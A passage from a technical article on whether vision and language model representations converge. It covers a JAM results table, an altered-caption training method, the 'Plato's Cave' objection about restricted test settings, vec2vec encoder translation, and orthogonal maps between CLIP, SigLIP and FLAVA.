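| JAM, with altered captions | 88% | 96% | 80% |
| CLIP, no further training | 81% | 78% | 65% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the same data | 75% | 93% | 67% |

The JAM rows use DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 2. In the 2026 workshop version, Yoon and colleagues report up to 80% fewer errors than CLIP and other methods of joining separate models.

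With ordinary pairs, the two models scored only slightly above chance on these details, so what they already had in common helped little. The gain from altered captions may also overstate what they learned about the images. An altered caption is always wrong during training, so the text autoencoder could learn to recognise the style of an alteration without using the photograph. Testing the trained system with the wrong photographs would show whether this happened. Larger language models brought no consistent improvement, which Yoon and colleagues attribute partly to their small training sets of 200 to 1,000 pairs.

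### Small category sets and individual passages

*Back Into Plato's Cave* objects that such results come from restricted settings, citing CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and don't extend to realistic image-text data. The objection is strong against the blind matching of images to class names. Averaging over a class removes the differences between individual photographs, on which vision and language models disagree most, and the larger tests used classes selected for agreement. The objection also applies to the single orthogonal map, which was tested on the same kind of labelled collection.

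It applies less well to vec2vec, which has no categories and has to find one passage among 8,192. But the passages come from one source, and both encoders receive the same text, so neither has information that the other lacks. The poor results on medical records suggest that the translators also work well only in a restricted setting, defined by the kind of text instead of a list of classes. Nobody has yet shown this level of accuracy between a purely visual model and a language model. A direct test would be to train a translator on individual photographs and unrelated captions, then try to match new photographs to their own captions.

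Two representations can differ even when translations between them are matched almost perfectly. Translation from Stella to Granite has an accuracy of 98%, but the average cosine between a translation and its target is 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37°. The translation only has to be closer to the right passage than to any other, and other passages can be much further away. A nonlinear translator like vec2vec can also stretch some distances and shrink others, so it can succeed even if the kernel matrices differ. It does need both encoders to keep enough information to identify a passage, and to arrange passages similarly enough for it to discover which regions correspond.

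An orthogonal map is a stricter test because it preserves every distance. If it mapped one model's vectors exactly onto the other's, the two kernel matrices would be equal after centring. In the experiment with CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, the mapped image vectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 with their targets, so a rotation explains much of the relation between those models but leaves differences that no rotation can remove.
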